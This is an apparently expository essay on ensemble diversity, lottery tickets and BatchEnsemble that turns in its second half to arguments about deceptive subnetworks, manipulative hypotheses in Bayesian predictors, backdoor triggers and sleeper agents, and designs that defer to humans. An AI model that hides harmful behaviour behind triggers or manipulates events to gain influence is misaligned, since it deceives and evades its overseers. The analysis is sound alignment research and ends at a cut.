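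*Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* compared networks trained from different random starting weights with samples drawn around each trained network. One sampling method applied dropout masks with various keep probabilities, and the other three moved the weights in random directions or drew them from normal distributions. With three architectures on CIFAR-10, the separately trained networks combined accuracy and disagreement better than samples from any of the four methods. The samples could differ more from the original network only by becoming less accurate. In a two-dimensional map of the predictions, each network's samples clustered around it and did not overlap with those of other networks. The gap between the samples and the separately trained networks grew with harder tasks and more powerful networks.

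Distance between weights was a poor guide to these differences. Some samples lay far from the original weights but made similar predictions. Fort and colleagues also connected two separately trained networks by a curved path along which accuracy stayed fairly constant but the predictions changed, so networks connected in this way can still compute different functions.

Seeing the training examples in a different order can also make networks disagree. Fort and colleagues varied the order and the starting weights independently, and found that the starting weights had the larger effect. The order mattered more at high learning rates. This agrees with Frankle and colleagues, who found that copies of one network, trained separately from an early step, can end in different regions. In all these runs, each network's weights change without regard to the others.

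The study is weaker evidence about heavy dropout. Fort and colleagues trained the two smaller networks with a drop rate of only 10%, and they sampled masks at keep probabilities that could differ from the one used in training. Networks trained with half their units dropped might have subnetworks that perform better when masks remove many units. The $-\log Z$ penalty suggests that those subnetworks would also agree more with each other, but Fort and colleagues didn't measure this.

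### Tickets that return to the same solution

*Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2022) found that a retrained lottery ticket mostly returns to its pruning solution, the sparse network left after deleting the small weights from the trained full network. This happens even though the ticket has its own training run, which seems to make it a more promising way to get a new ensemble member.

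The tickets started closer to the pruning solution than networks with the same mask and fresh random weights did. They ended in the same low-loss region as the pruning solution and made similar predictions, while the networks with fresh weights ended elsewhere and differed more from one another. As a result, an ensemble of tickets from the same pruning solution gained much less from averaging than an ensemble of sparse networks with different random starts.

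The mask itself helps a ticket return to the pruning solution. Suppose training moves two weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.02, and pruning sets the second to 0. The full network started 0.34 from its solution, while the ticket starts at 0.7 and 0, only 0.20 from the pruning solution at 0.9 and 0.

Tickets from separately trained full networks can still differ, since each returns to a different solution. But a hundred tickets from one trained network may behave almost like one model, and their success when retrained doesn't show that the original network contained a hundred competing predictors.

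### BatchEnsemble: separate scalings of shared weights

Some researchers have tried to build the members of an ensemble into a single network on purpose. In BatchEnsemble, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020, all members share a weight matrix $W$ in each layer, and member $i$ has two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$:

$$W_i = W \odot \left(r_i s_i^\top\right)$$

The vector $s_i$ rescales the layer's inputs and $r_i$ rescales its outputs. If their entries are all zeros and ones, they mask units as dropout does, so BatchEnsemble can represent every pair of members that dropout can in such a layer, and many others. Its members are still much more constrained than separate networks. For example, in a layer with several inputs and outputs, two members whose weights are all non-zero can't differ in just one weight.

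Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) compared BatchEnsemble with a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds, using four members for each ensemble and four passes for dropout. They also tested the networks on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that contains none of the CIFAR-10 classes.

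The last three columns of the table measure disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the members' average entropy. The result is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Loss, CIFAR-10 | Disagreement, CIFAR-10 | Disagreement, corrupted | Disagreement, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | – | – | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
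| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |

On images of house numbers, where uncertainty would be most appropriate, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed about 1/28 as much as separate networks. The dropout samples disagreed roughly half as much as separate networks, but their average was no more accurate than the single network on the ordinary images. Zamyatin and colleagues used dropout only for prediction, at a rate of 10%, so some of that disagreement may come from damage to a network that was not trained with missing units.

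In a small network for the MNIST digits, BatchEnsemble's members almost never chose different labels, even on corrupted digits and pictures of clothing, and their weights pointed in nearly the same direction. Separately trained networks disagreed substantially. BatchEnsemble needed only 11.2 million weights, compared with 44.7 million for the deep ensemble, but training still took 61 minutes instead of 75 because every member processed every example.

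Fredsgaard and Schmidt had already found, in November 2025, that the result depends on the initial values of the members' vectors. Zamyatin and colleagues drew these values from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so every member started as a moderate distortion of the same network. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared this distribution with a narrower one and with random signs, where each entry is 1 or −1.

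A short calculation shows how different these starts are. For normal entries with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the cosine similarity between two members' starting weights in a large layer is about

$$\frac{1}{(1+\sigma^2)^2}$$

This is 0.98 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.64 for $\sigma = 0.5$. With random signs it is about zero, because two members agree on the sign of a weight half the time. Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained four members on CIFAR-10 with a shared validation set and measured disagreements of 0.007 for $\sigma = 0.1$, 0.026 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.106 for random signs, compared with 0.086 for a deep ensemble.

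BatchEnsemble can therefore produce members that disagree as much as separate networks do, even though they share nearly all their parameters. But the disagreement was less useful. The version with random signs had an error of 7.9%, compared with 6.7% for the deep ensemble, perhaps because the shared weights had to serve four very different networks.

The members in the MNIST experiment also seem to have become more similar during training, since starting with $\sigma = 0.5$ implies a cosine of about 0.64 and the final value was close to 1. Gillis and Trappenberg suggest that the gradients of the shared weights overwhelm the small differences between members. Each member had its own loss, but all of them learned the same labels from the same images, so nothing in the losses encouraged them to differ.

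### Separate inputs and separate blocks

*Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2021) changes the training task instead. Its method, MIMO (multi-input multi-output), feeds two or three different images into one network at once and trains the first output to label the first image, the second output to label the second, and so on. To make a prediction, MIMO feeds the same image into every input and averages the outputs.

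This separates the members because the images in each group are drawn independently, so the second image is useless for labelling the first. Suppose the first output is $f(x_1) + g(x_2)$, where $g$ averages zero over the second image. Its expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y_1 - f(x_1))^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[g(x_2)^2\right]$$

The second term is smallest when the first output does not depend on the second image. The network therefore has to process each image through largely separate features, without anyone choosing a mask in advance. Havasi and colleagues found that the resulting subnetworks reached different solutions, much as separate training runs do. The task only forces the outputs to use separate information. The subnetworks could still learn the same function, but they start out different because different random weights feed each output.

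Each subnetwork needs its own share of the units, so adding subnetworks leaves less capacity for each. Hurtik, Vajgl and colleagues (2026), who propose another design in *Virtual neural networks*, put the ideal number of subnetworks in MIMO at only two or three.

Hurtik and colleagues start with a few complete networks, usually two, and cut each into blocks of layers. A virtual network takes each block from one of these physical networks at random. ResNet-20 has 11 blocks, so two physical networks allow $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ combinations. Two virtual networks share about half their blocks on average. Training minimises the loss of their average prediction plus 0.15 times the sum of their individual losses:

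$$L = L_{\text{average}} + 0.15 \sum_i L_i$$

Without the individual losses, training was slow and the results were poor. When the individual losses were given a weight above 0.4, accuracy fell by more than ten points. The table shows the best of ten runs for each method on CIFAR-10. Masksembles is a related method in which all members share one set of weights and each has a fixed dropout mask.

| Method | Weights (millions) | Accuracy | Share of labels on which members differ |
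|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-20 | 0.27 | 91.70% | – |
| Masksembles, five masks | 0.27 | 83.15% | 0.13 |
| Two separate networks | 0.54 | 92.76% | 0.09 |
| Four separate networks | 1.08 | 93.42% | 0.09 |
| Twenty virtual networks from two | 0.54 | 93.40% | 0.08 |

The virtual networks matched four separate networks while using half as many weights, though prediction took 53 milliseconds per batch instead of 15. Some of the gain may not come from averaging. The best virtual network was 92.10% accurate when run alone, so training each block in combination with several others seems to have improved the blocks themselves, as dropout is supposed to do for units.

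The members also stayed different. In one run with twenty virtual networks, their divergence fell at first and then levelled off well above zero. Adding an explicit reward for disagreement left the network no better than random guessing. Hurtik and colleagues conclude that it is better to let differences arise where they reduce the loss.

Raw disagreement can be misleading when networks have different error rates. The members of Masksembles disagreed on more labels than separate networks did, but also made about twice as many mistakes. Dividing disagreement by the error rate, as Fort and colleagues did, gives roughly 0.8 for Masksembles and 1.1 for two separate networks.

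A virtual network is a kind of subnetwork, because choosing one block at each position is the same as masking out the other. Masking can therefore produce subnetworks that differ, if the parts being selected from already differ. Here the blocks differed because they came from two separate random starts. BatchEnsemble used random signs to create differences, and MIMO adds a training task that penalises shared features. Ordinary dropout has neither source of difference, since all its masks are applied to one set of weights and every subnetwork is trained on the same labels.

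### Could one larger network do as well?

Differences between members matter less if a single network can achieve the same results. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that a larger network can reproduce the advantages usually credited to deep ensembles, including better uncertainty estimates and better performance on unfamiliar data. They found that an ensemble's accuracy on ordinary data largely predicts its performance on unfamiliar data, as it does for single networks. Averaging also tended to help most on the same inputs where a larger network improved most, so disagreement between members may show where they lack capacity.

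Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) give a theoretical reason in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They study random-feature models, which keep a layer of random hidden units fixed and train only the output weights. When such a model has more units than training examples, many settings of the output weights fit the data exactly, and the model uses the one with the smallest norm.

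One training example is enough to show the result. Suppose its target is $y$, and that unit $j$ outputs $u_j$ for the training input and $v_j$ for a new input. The smallest weights that fit the example are $y u_j / \sum_k u_k^2$, so the prediction for the new input is

$$f = y\, \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\sum_j u_j^2}$$

Let the units' outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$ between the two inputs. Then $v_j = \rho u_j + \varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is noise independent of $u_j$, and

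$$f = \rho y + y\, \frac{\sum_j u_j \varepsilon_j}{\sum_j u_j^2}$$

The last term averages to zero over random draws of the units, at any width. It also disappears as a single model becomes infinitely wide. An infinite ensemble of narrow models and one infinitely wide model therefore make the same prediction, $\rho y$.

Finite models behave almost the same way. With $D$ units, the variance of the last term is $y^2(1-\rho^2)/(D-2)$. Averaging two models of 100 units reduces the variance to $y^2(1-\rho^2)/196$, while a single model of 200 units has a variance of $y^2(1-\rho^2)/198$. The members also disagree less as they get wider, even though they are still trained on the same single example. Dern and colleagues conclude that this disagreement measures the expected effect of adding capacity, not uncertainty in the usual sense.

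In this setting, a wide model behaves like an average of narrower models. But those narrower models are separately trained networks, not subnetworks of the wide model. If we delete half of the wide model's units without retraining, the remaining units no longer fit the training example. A network's output can therefore match an ensemble's average even if none of its subnetworks performs well alone.

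Gillis and Trappenberg mention related work by Kirsch (2025), which suggests that a large network may already act like an implicit ensemble. If so, separately trained large networks agree more with each other, and their disagreement no longer reveals much uncertainty.

The main reply is that deep networks learn features, whereas random-feature models don't. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies data in which each of several features is enough to identify a class. For example, a car may be recognisable from its wheels or its headlights. Once a network learns one of these features, it classifies most training images correctly, and the gradient for learning the other becomes small. It then memorises the few images that lack the learned feature. Which feature it learns depends on its random initial weights.

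Suppose 80% of car images show both wheels and headlights, 10% show only wheels and 10% show only headlights. A network that has learned only one of these features misses the 10% of images that lack it. If each of five networks learns one of the two features at random, they all learn the same one with probability 1/16. The ensemble therefore misses about 0.6% of the images on average (10% × 1/16), provided that the networks that haven't learned the relevant feature don't confidently outvote the others.

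This theory also predicts that separate training matters. Allen-Zhu and Li report that training the average of several networks together, as one large model, gives little of the benefit of training them separately and averaging afterwards. Once one of the jointly trained networks has learned to detect the wheels, the combined error is small, so further training does little to make the others detect the headlights. By contrast, joint training works well for random-feature models.

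Comparisons at roughly equal size give the reply some support. In experiments by Hurtik and colleagues, two separate EfficientNet-B0 networks with 8.0 million weights in total reached 95.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while one larger EfficientNet-B2 with 7.7 million reached 95.05%. But each figure comes from a single run, and the networks were all trained with the same settings. In the same study, a ResNet with 164 layers did slightly worse than one with 20, which suggests that the settings didn't suit larger networks.

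The advantage also depends on the task. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many uncertainty methods using the same ResNet-50 design on ImageNet. A single network was highly competitive at choosing which images not to classify, but deep ensembles were clearly better at recognising images very different from the training data. This doesn't refute Abe and colleagues, whose claim concerns larger networks, because the single network here was no larger than one ensemble member.

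A single network is sometimes large enough to match an ensemble's accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for their kind of data, it can do so by learning to reproduce the ensemble's output probabilities instead of the true labels. The ensemble may give a car with visible headlights a slightly higher probability of being a cat, because headlights can resemble a cat's eyes. Training on these probabilities pushes the network to learn the second feature, which ordinary training does little to encourage.

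## The argument that subnetworks of one network could have different goals

One network may recognise cars by their wheels and another by their headlights, but both have learned the same task. Networks with different goals would differ more. The alignment researcher Abram Demski argues in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that an untrained network may already contain a deceptive agent if certain versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis are right. Demski reached a related worry by asking what happens when hypotheses can influence the events they predict. Both arguments treat a network as a collection of competing hypotheses, so they depend on how accurate that description is.

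### When a sub-model has a goal

A thermostat is one of Demski's examples of a simple system that steers towards an outcome. It turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one, and both actions bring the room to the same temperature. By this standard, a sub-model has a goal if, running alone under one fixed mask, it steers towards the same outcome from many starting points. Two sub-models have different goals if they steer the same situation towards different outcomes.

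How often dropout samples or ensemble members disagree can't show whether their goals differ. Suppose one thermostat is set to 18 degrees and another to 22. They act alike in every room colder than 18 or warmer than 22, so if all the training examples come from such rooms, no test on those examples can tell them apart. A faulty thermostat that is set to 18 degrees but gives the wrong output for a random 10% of readings disagrees with the first one much more often, yet it keeps the room at about the same temperature.

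Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a definition based on steering alone covers almost any highly competent system. Demski responded by excluding totally myopic systems, though he wasn't sure how to define "myopic". Roughly, a myopic question-answering system gives each answer without regard to its later effects. Its answers may be badly wrong, but the errors don't push the world in any consistent direction.

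Demski also considers a stricter definition, which requires a system to represent its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and to plan by combining the two. He argues that if a system has no such objective, one learned misbehaviour gives little reason to expect others that serve the same end. A commenter disagreed, arguing that many interlocking rules of thumb could together implement a goal that no single part represents. The behavioural definition covers both explicitly represented goals and goals implemented by many rules together.

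Sharing weights doesn't prevent subnetworks from having different goals. Suppose a network chooses between two actions by adding a score for profit to a score for safety. Action A scores 3 for profit and −5 for safety, while action B scores 1 for each. The full network chooses B, because B's total is 2 and A's is −2. If a mask deletes the unit that carries the safety score, the remaining subnetwork chooses A. This subnetwork shares all its knowledge with the full network, but it always picks the most profitable action. The full network never behaves that way, so a subnetwork with a bad goal is dangerous only if something can give it control.

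Different behaviour on different inputs doesn't require different goals either. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, can spell correctly but tends to continue a misspelled prompt with more misspellings. Demski describes this as hiding its intelligence in small ways. A commenter replied that GPT-3 learned to predict text, and misspelled text usually continues with more misspellings. That single objective explains both behaviours, so there is no need to imagine a careful writer and a careless one inside the network, each taking over on different prompts.

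### How Bayes' rule can favour manipulation

Demski's Bayesian argument begins with a predictor that holds a large, fixed set of hypotheses and reweights them by Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis is a program that outputs predictions and can also write to a diagnostic log. People read the log and focus more on the more probable hypotheses. A hypothesis could therefore affect the world, for example by writing stock tips in the log that readers act on.

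Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting events better than its rivals do, so making the world equally easier for all of them to predict doesn't help it. If a message in the log raises every hypothesis's probability for what happens from 0.5 to 0.9, all these probabilities rise by the same factor and no weight changes. A hypothesis gains weight by causing an event that it predicts and the others don't.

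Suppose a manipulative hypothesis starts with a weight of 1% and gives its chosen event a probability of 90%, while all the others give it 1%. If the event happens, the manipulator's new weight is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.48$$

If the event happens a second time, the weight rises to 99%. The first occurrence also harms the predictor as a whole, giving it a logarithmic loss of 3.97, compared with 0.02 if the event had not happened, because its average probability for the event was only 1.9%. Demski compares this with a gene that makes the air worse for every animal, but slightly less so for its carriers. Such a gene can spread until the whole species dies out.

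The manipulator also loses weight when it fails. If the event doesn't happen, its odds fall by a factor of about 10, because it gave that result a probability of 10% and its rivals gave it 99%. To gain weight in the long run at these probabilities, it has to succeed in more than about 34% of its attempts. That is hard at the start, when it has little weight and few people follow its advice.

A more modest manipulator can gain weight even if it starts with little. If it succeeds 5% of the time and predicts a 5% chance, each success multiplies its odds by 5 and each failure multiplies them by 0.96. Its odds grow by a geometric average of about 4% per attempt, so it needs about 110 attempts to raise its weight from 1% to 50%. As its weight grows, people pay more attention to it, which should make later attempts more successful.

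Another commenter objected that hypotheses in probability theory are static descriptions and can't want anything or print messages. Demski replied that a practical system might implement each hypothesis as a program with many effects. By "want" he meant only that programs with this behaviour tend to gain weight. The same incentive arises without the log whenever people act on the predictions themselves.

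The manipulation could happen without any hypothesis planning it. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, suggested that a program might by chance write random text to the log and gain weight because it could predict that text better than its rivals. He added that this works only if the log is part of what the system predicts. If the text affects the predicted events only by influencing people, being able to predict the text may give no advantage.

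### Whether tickets compete as hypotheses do

Demski extends the argument to neural networks through the idea that a large network works "primarily like a bag of hypotheses". If it does, different parts of the network might compete for control, and the winner might be the one best at causing events that the others fail to predict. He also warns against generalizing too quickly from Bayes' rule to gradient descent, which gradually modifies a single hypothesis instead of choosing among many.

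The argument assumes that the network can influence its training data. Demski agreed with a critic that it doesn't apply directly to a fixed training set, where nothing the network does can change the next example. That excludes most language-model pretraining, which uses text collected in advance. The argument is more relevant to online learning, where new data arrive while the system is in use, and to reinforcement learning, where a model's actions affect the data it receives next.

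Another reader considered active learning, in which a system chooses its own training examples. Parts of a network might then compete to bring in examples they do well on. But he found it hard to see this as a fault, because a part that does better than the rest has usually learned something true that the others haven't. It becomes a fault if the system itself created the fact that gives the part its advantage.

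The same critic raised a more basic objection, that nobody can say where the tickets are. Demski answered with a deliberately simplified picture in which each unit in the second-to-last layer is the output of one ticket. If $t_k(x)$ is ticket $k$'s output and $v_k$ its weight in the final sum, then

$$f(x) = \sum_k v_k\, t_k(x), \qquad v_k \leftarrow v_k + \eta\,(y - f(x))\, t_k(x)$$

where the second formula is the gradient step for half the squared error. In Demski's story, one malign ticket is the best predictor overall. Training lowers its weight when it passes on bad information, but it more than recovers on other examples, and it manipulates events so that its rivals predict badly.

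In the simplified network, the manipulator also gains weight, but more slowly than under Bayes' rule. Suppose the manipulator outputs 1 when its event is about to happen and the rival tickets output 0. The manipulator's weight is 0.01, the rivals' weights total 0.99, and the learning rate is 0.1. When the event happens, $y = 1$ and the network's output is 0.01, so the manipulator's weight rises to 0.109. Its weight passes one half after seven such events, whereas under Bayes' rule two events take it to 99%. The rivals' total weight stays at 0.99, because a ticket that outputs 0 gets no update to its final weight. Bayes' rule would reduce the rivals' weight.

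A bigger difference is that gradient descent also changes the tickets. A weight inside ticket $k$ has a gradient proportional to $v_k$, so at the start the rivals' internal weights change 99 times as fast as the manipulator's, if all the tickets are equally sensitive to their own weights. If anything in the input indicates that the event is coming, the rivals can learn to predict it too. The manipulator would then lose the advantage it had from being the only ticket that predicted the event. Bayes' rule preserves that advantage only because its hypotheses never change.

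Demski's reply depends on a strong version of the ticket hypothesis, in which training does little more than strengthen good tickets and weaken bad ones. Frankle and Carbin's original experiments don't fit that version well, because the weights in their winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights. Martinelli and colleagues reject the idea that tickets win or lose independently of one another.

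The argument also depends on tickets not overlapping, but subnetworks defined by masks normally share weights, so strengthening one changes others. Some groups of units may act as separate competitors, but researchers would have to identify them before testing the argument.

Demski gives another example in which gradient descent doesn't account for all of a network's effects. The loss depends on the output $X$ and an internal unit $Y$, but the training rule tracks only the effect of $X$. Under this loss, a large gap between $X$ and $Y$ favours a high $X$, which favours a small gap. A small gap favours a low $X$, which favours a large gap again, so the network can cycle forever. This shows that training can fail to minimise the loss, but it is weak evidence for sub-models with goals because the network isn't steering towards any outcome.

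### The argument from altered training data

Demski's other argument doesn't require the network to influence its data. It starts from backdoor attacks, in which someone adds examples to the training data that teach a network to misbehave when it sees a particular trigger. The network behaves normally otherwise. He asks us to compare the actual training process, $T$, with an altered one, $T'$, and reasons as follows:

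1. With enough ingenuity, someone could design $T'$ so that the resulting network behaves almost exactly as intended on the examples in $T$, but harmfully on some others.
2. If training works by finding a good ticket, the ticket that $T'$ finds must already be in the untrained network.
3. The same untrained network is the starting point for $T$, so the harmful ticket is there too.
4. That ticket performs well on $T$, so ordinary training has no reason to reject it and might end up selecting it.

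The first step is well supported. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, Hubinger describes how he and his colleagues deliberately built models with hidden harmful behaviour for their paper "Sleeper Agents" and then tested ways to remove it. Demski first saw the argument as an objection to the ticket hypothesis because he found its conclusion silly, but he later became less sure that it was wrong.

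If the argument succeeds, it weakens a common plan for training safe AI, which is to start with a network that isn't deceptive and use methods that keep it that way. The plan relies on the assumption that random weights can't be deceptive. On the bag-of-hypotheses view, which Demski calls the ensemble learning hypothesis, a network big enough to represent both an honest policy and a deceptive one would have to contain both before the first training step. He acknowledges that the argument is "a bit sloppy".

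"Deceptive" can mean two very different things here. In Hubinger's strict sense, as Demski describes it, a deceptive system has an objective that differs from the training objective and extends over many training steps. It also understands the training process and cooperates with it to keep that objective. The altered-data argument depends only on a policy that behaves well on the training examples and badly somewhere else. A random network might contain a crude form of this weaker kind of deception without containing anything that understands training.

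### Was the harmful policy there before training?

A commenter on *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* suggested that the altered training might create the harmful policy instead of finding it. The commenter's analogy was that someone might be able to brainwash you into becoming violent when you hear a codeword. In a sense, whatever makes this possible is already in you, but it is just you, and you won't become violent unless someone brainwashes you. Demski agreed that this reply fits the original ticket hypothesis, in which a ticket is only a good starting point for learning, and would remove the concern. The reply works less well for Wentworth's tangent-space version, in which each ticket is already a complete function.

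Experiments with backdoors fit this reply. *Quarantine Sparsity Can Uncover the Trojan Attack Trigger for Free* (Chen, 2022) shows that pruning a poisoned image classifier can isolate a subnetwork that keeps nearly all of the backdoor but does no better than chance on normal images. So one part of a network can carry a harmful response separately from the useful ones. But the network had already trained on the poisoned data when it was pruned, so the result doesn't show that the harmful response was there before training.

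*Subliminal Learning, the Lottery-Ticket Hypothesis, and Mode Connectivity*, a blog post, suggests a different role for the starting weights. In subliminal learning, a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs picks up one of the teacher's traits, even if the outputs seem unrelated to it. The post suggests this happens because models with the same starting weights tend to use the same small set of weights. When the teacher's training changes those weights to encode a trait, imitating the teacher changes them in the student too. If this is right, sharing starting weights makes the trait easier to pass on, but the trait comes from the teacher's training. The need for rewinding also makes it harder to claim that a finished policy existed before training.

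Another reader replied that even a rock "contains" many deceptive agents in the same sense, if we view it as a giant mixture of computations. The existence proofs for lottery tickets support this reply, because they apply to harmful and harmless policies alike, and the mask determines which one we get. A harmful policy isn't present in a sense that should worry us until training selects it.

The last step of the argument, that ordinary training does not select against the harmful ticket, applies equally to harmless policies. Suppose 20 inputs never appear in training, and a policy can behave well or badly on each. Then 1,048,576 policies behave identically on the training data, and the same step applies to every one of them, including the one that behaves well on all 20 inputs. To predict which policy training produces, we need to know how likely each one is.

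Counting policies doesn't answer this, because some policies correspond to many more settings of the weights than others. Suppose a network has 30 weights, each of which can take two values. If a good policy fixes 10 of them and leaves the rest free, $2^{20}$ settings produce it. If adding a hidden trigger fixes another 5, only $2^{15}$ settings produce the version with the trigger, so a random setting is 32 times as likely to give the good policy as the version with the trigger. In a discussion of such arguments, Hubinger said that the ones he favours have always counted settings of the weights, not functions.

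His case for expecting deception instead compares two kinds of network that behave well in training. A network that does so because it has the intended goal must represent that goal, which may be complicated. But a network with almost any other long-term goal could also behave well if it worked out that cooperating would help it later. That goal could be very simple, so many more settings of the weights might produce this kind of network. The argument applies only to a network that can already reason about its own training. Deception may be a serious concern for advanced systems, but the argument gives no reason to think that random weights contain such a network.

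### Would training strengthen a small harmful part?

Even if a harmful part exists at the start, it has to survive training. A third objection in the comments was that deception would not benefit a tiny deceptive part, just as lying isn't worth it for people who are very bad at it. By this argument, gradient descent should strengthen deception only when the network is already good enough at it for more deception to reduce the loss. Demski agreed that the level of skill required depends on the training method, but said that anyone who relies on starting from a safe network needs to say what that level is.

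It also matters whether the harmful part is active during training. If it affects the output only when a trigger appears, and the trigger never appears in training, its weights get no gradient from the training examples, so those examples neither strengthen nor correct it. Weight decay would gradually remove it, because weight decay shrinks all weights, including unused ones. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.01%, unused ones fall to about 0.005% of their original size after 100,000 steps. A harmful policy that uses the same units as the network's normal behaviour wouldn't disappear this way, because the training examples would keep those units active.

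Another suggestion was that benign tickets might outnumber the harmful ones. Demski accepted this as a possible defence if the mathematics holds for a particular training method. That depends on what training does with the tickets that fit the data. Suppose 1% of them are harmful. If training picks one at random, there is a 1% chance that a harmful one controls the whole network. If training averages them all, every trained network contains some harmful influence, and the effect of that influence depends on the kind of average.

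### What a 1% component can do

A simple illustration shows how much the kind of average matters. Suppose a network combines two components, one with a weight of 1% and the other with 99%. When a trigger appears, the small component performs a harmful action with probability $1 - 10^{-6}$, while the large one gives that action a probability of only $10^{-6}$. The arithmetic mean is

$$0.01 \times (1 - 10^{-6}) + 0.99 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.01$$

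In a million such situations, the network would act harmfully about 10,000 times.

The normalised geometric mean gives a very different result. With two possible outcomes, it is the same as averaging the components' log-odds, which are about 13.8 and −13.8:

$$0.01 \times 13.8 + 0.99 \times (-13.8) \approx -13.5$$

This corresponds to a probability of about 1.3 in a million, hardly more than it would be without the harmful component. When the masks apply only to the last hidden layer, weight scaling computes this kind of average exactly. To the extent that a trained network is such an average, a small harmful component with probabilities like these would have almost no effect.

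But the protection disappears if the small component can produce extreme values. If its log-odds were about 1,368 instead of 13.8, it would cancel the other 99% and bring the probability to one half. Logits in a neural network have no fixed upper bound, so we can't determine how much damage a component could do from its weight alone.

Alternatively, a network might switch between its components:

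$$p(y \mid x) = g(x)\, p_{\text{harmful}}(y \mid x) + (1 - g(x))\, p_{\text{normal}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $g(x)$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The formula has the form of a mixture, but its weights depend on the input, and for any given input one component alone determines the output. A single rectified linear unit can compute $g(x)$. If $t$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, $\max(0, 6t - 5)$ is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it.

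The table compares the three ways of combining the two components, assuming that both give the harmful action a probability of one in a million when there is no trigger.

| Method | Harmful action without trigger | Harmful action with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| Average of log-odds | 1 in a million | 1.3 in a million |
| Switch | 1 in a million | Almost certain |

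A backdoor behaves like the switch. A network does not need competing sub-models to have one, because a single function can respond unusually to one special input. Evidence that networks can have backdoors is therefore not evidence that they average over their subnetworks.

The difference between averaging and switching is even larger for goals, because achieving a goal usually takes more than one action. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten harmful actions in a row. If the network samples each action separately from the arithmetic mean, with a 1% chance of a harmful action each time, the plan succeeds with probability $10^{-20}$. If the network picks one component at the start and uses it for all ten actions, the chance is about 1%. Averaging at every step still leaves a 63% chance of at least one harmful action in 100 steps, but it makes it very hard for a small component to carry out a long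 plan. A sub-model with a different goal would therefore be most dangerous if it could stay in control from one step to the next.

A mixture over whole sequences can produce that kind of control, because each action shifts the components' weights by Bayes' rule, as a prompt does. If the harmful component starts with a weight of 1%, one harmful action raises its weight to about 99.99%, so the next action is almost certain to be harmful too.

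### What an explicit set of hypotheses makes possible

If a system really keeps a set of separate hypotheses, its designers can use them to make it safer. Hubinger made this point in a discussion of a proposed algorithm that keeps many models, tracks their posterior probabilities and acts only when they agree. If the true model is among them, every action the algorithm takes must match that model's output. He argued that a single network trained to be cautious doesn't offer this guarantee, because we can't be sure it has learned to pursue the objective we trained it on.

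One simple version would give each action the lowest probability it has under any of the models, and use the remaining probability to ask a person to decide. Suppose the same two components as before are choosing between a harmful action and a safe one. Each action has a probability of one in a million under one of the components, so the system acts on its own in only about two cases in a million and asks a person in the rest. If the person chooses the safe action and the system updates by Bayes' rule, the harmful component loses nearly all its weight. The harmful component can therefore make the system slow and annoying, but it can't cause much harm.

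The guarantee fails if the set doesn't contain the true model or a good enough approximation to it. The system could also drop the true model if it keeps only the hypotheses that look most probable early on. Keeping a large set of detailed models of the world takes far more computation than training one network, so Hubinger doubts that developers would use such a method for powerful systems.

Hubinger's opponent in the discussion thought the gap between Bayesian methods and gradient descent was smaller than Hubinger did, arguing that any effective learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian learning in some sense, so it might be possible to prove similar bounds for neural networks. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something approximately Bayesian, but thought it was closer to finding the single most probable model than to keeping several. In that case, there would be no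 other models whose agreement the system could require.

Testing a single network can't fully replace such a guarantee. If a network fails at random in one case out of 1,000, the chance that it passes 3,000 independent tests is about 5%. But a network that misbehaves only under a particular condition can pass any number of tests in which the condition never occurs. Hubinger's example is a network that misbehaves only after it sees evidence that someone has factored a certain enormous number. Testers can't fake this evidence because they don't know the factors.

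The discussion also covered training several networks from different random starts, which would provide an explicit set of models, much like a deep ensemble. But Hubinger expected networks trained by the same method to behave in highly correlated ways. Suppose each of five networks has a 10% chance of learning the same harmful policy. If the chances are independent, all five learn it in one case out of 100,000, and requiring them to agree would almost always block it. If a flaw in their shared training data causes the policy, all five might learn it together, and the requirement would then fail in 10% of cases.

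## Experiments on subnetworks that generalise differently

Hubinger expected networks trained by the same method to behave in highly correlated ways. They usually do on familiar inputs, but they can differ greatly on new kinds of input, and so can subnetworks of a single network. Two models may use different rules for the same task; one might compare words while the other works out who did what to whom. They may also have different dispositions, which are tendencies that appear across many tasks, such as giving reckless advice. A difference in goals requires more, because a model with a goal steers towards the same outcome from many starting points. It also matters whether a subnetwork influences the intact network or behaves distinctively only after a mask isolates it.

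### A hundred copies of one language model

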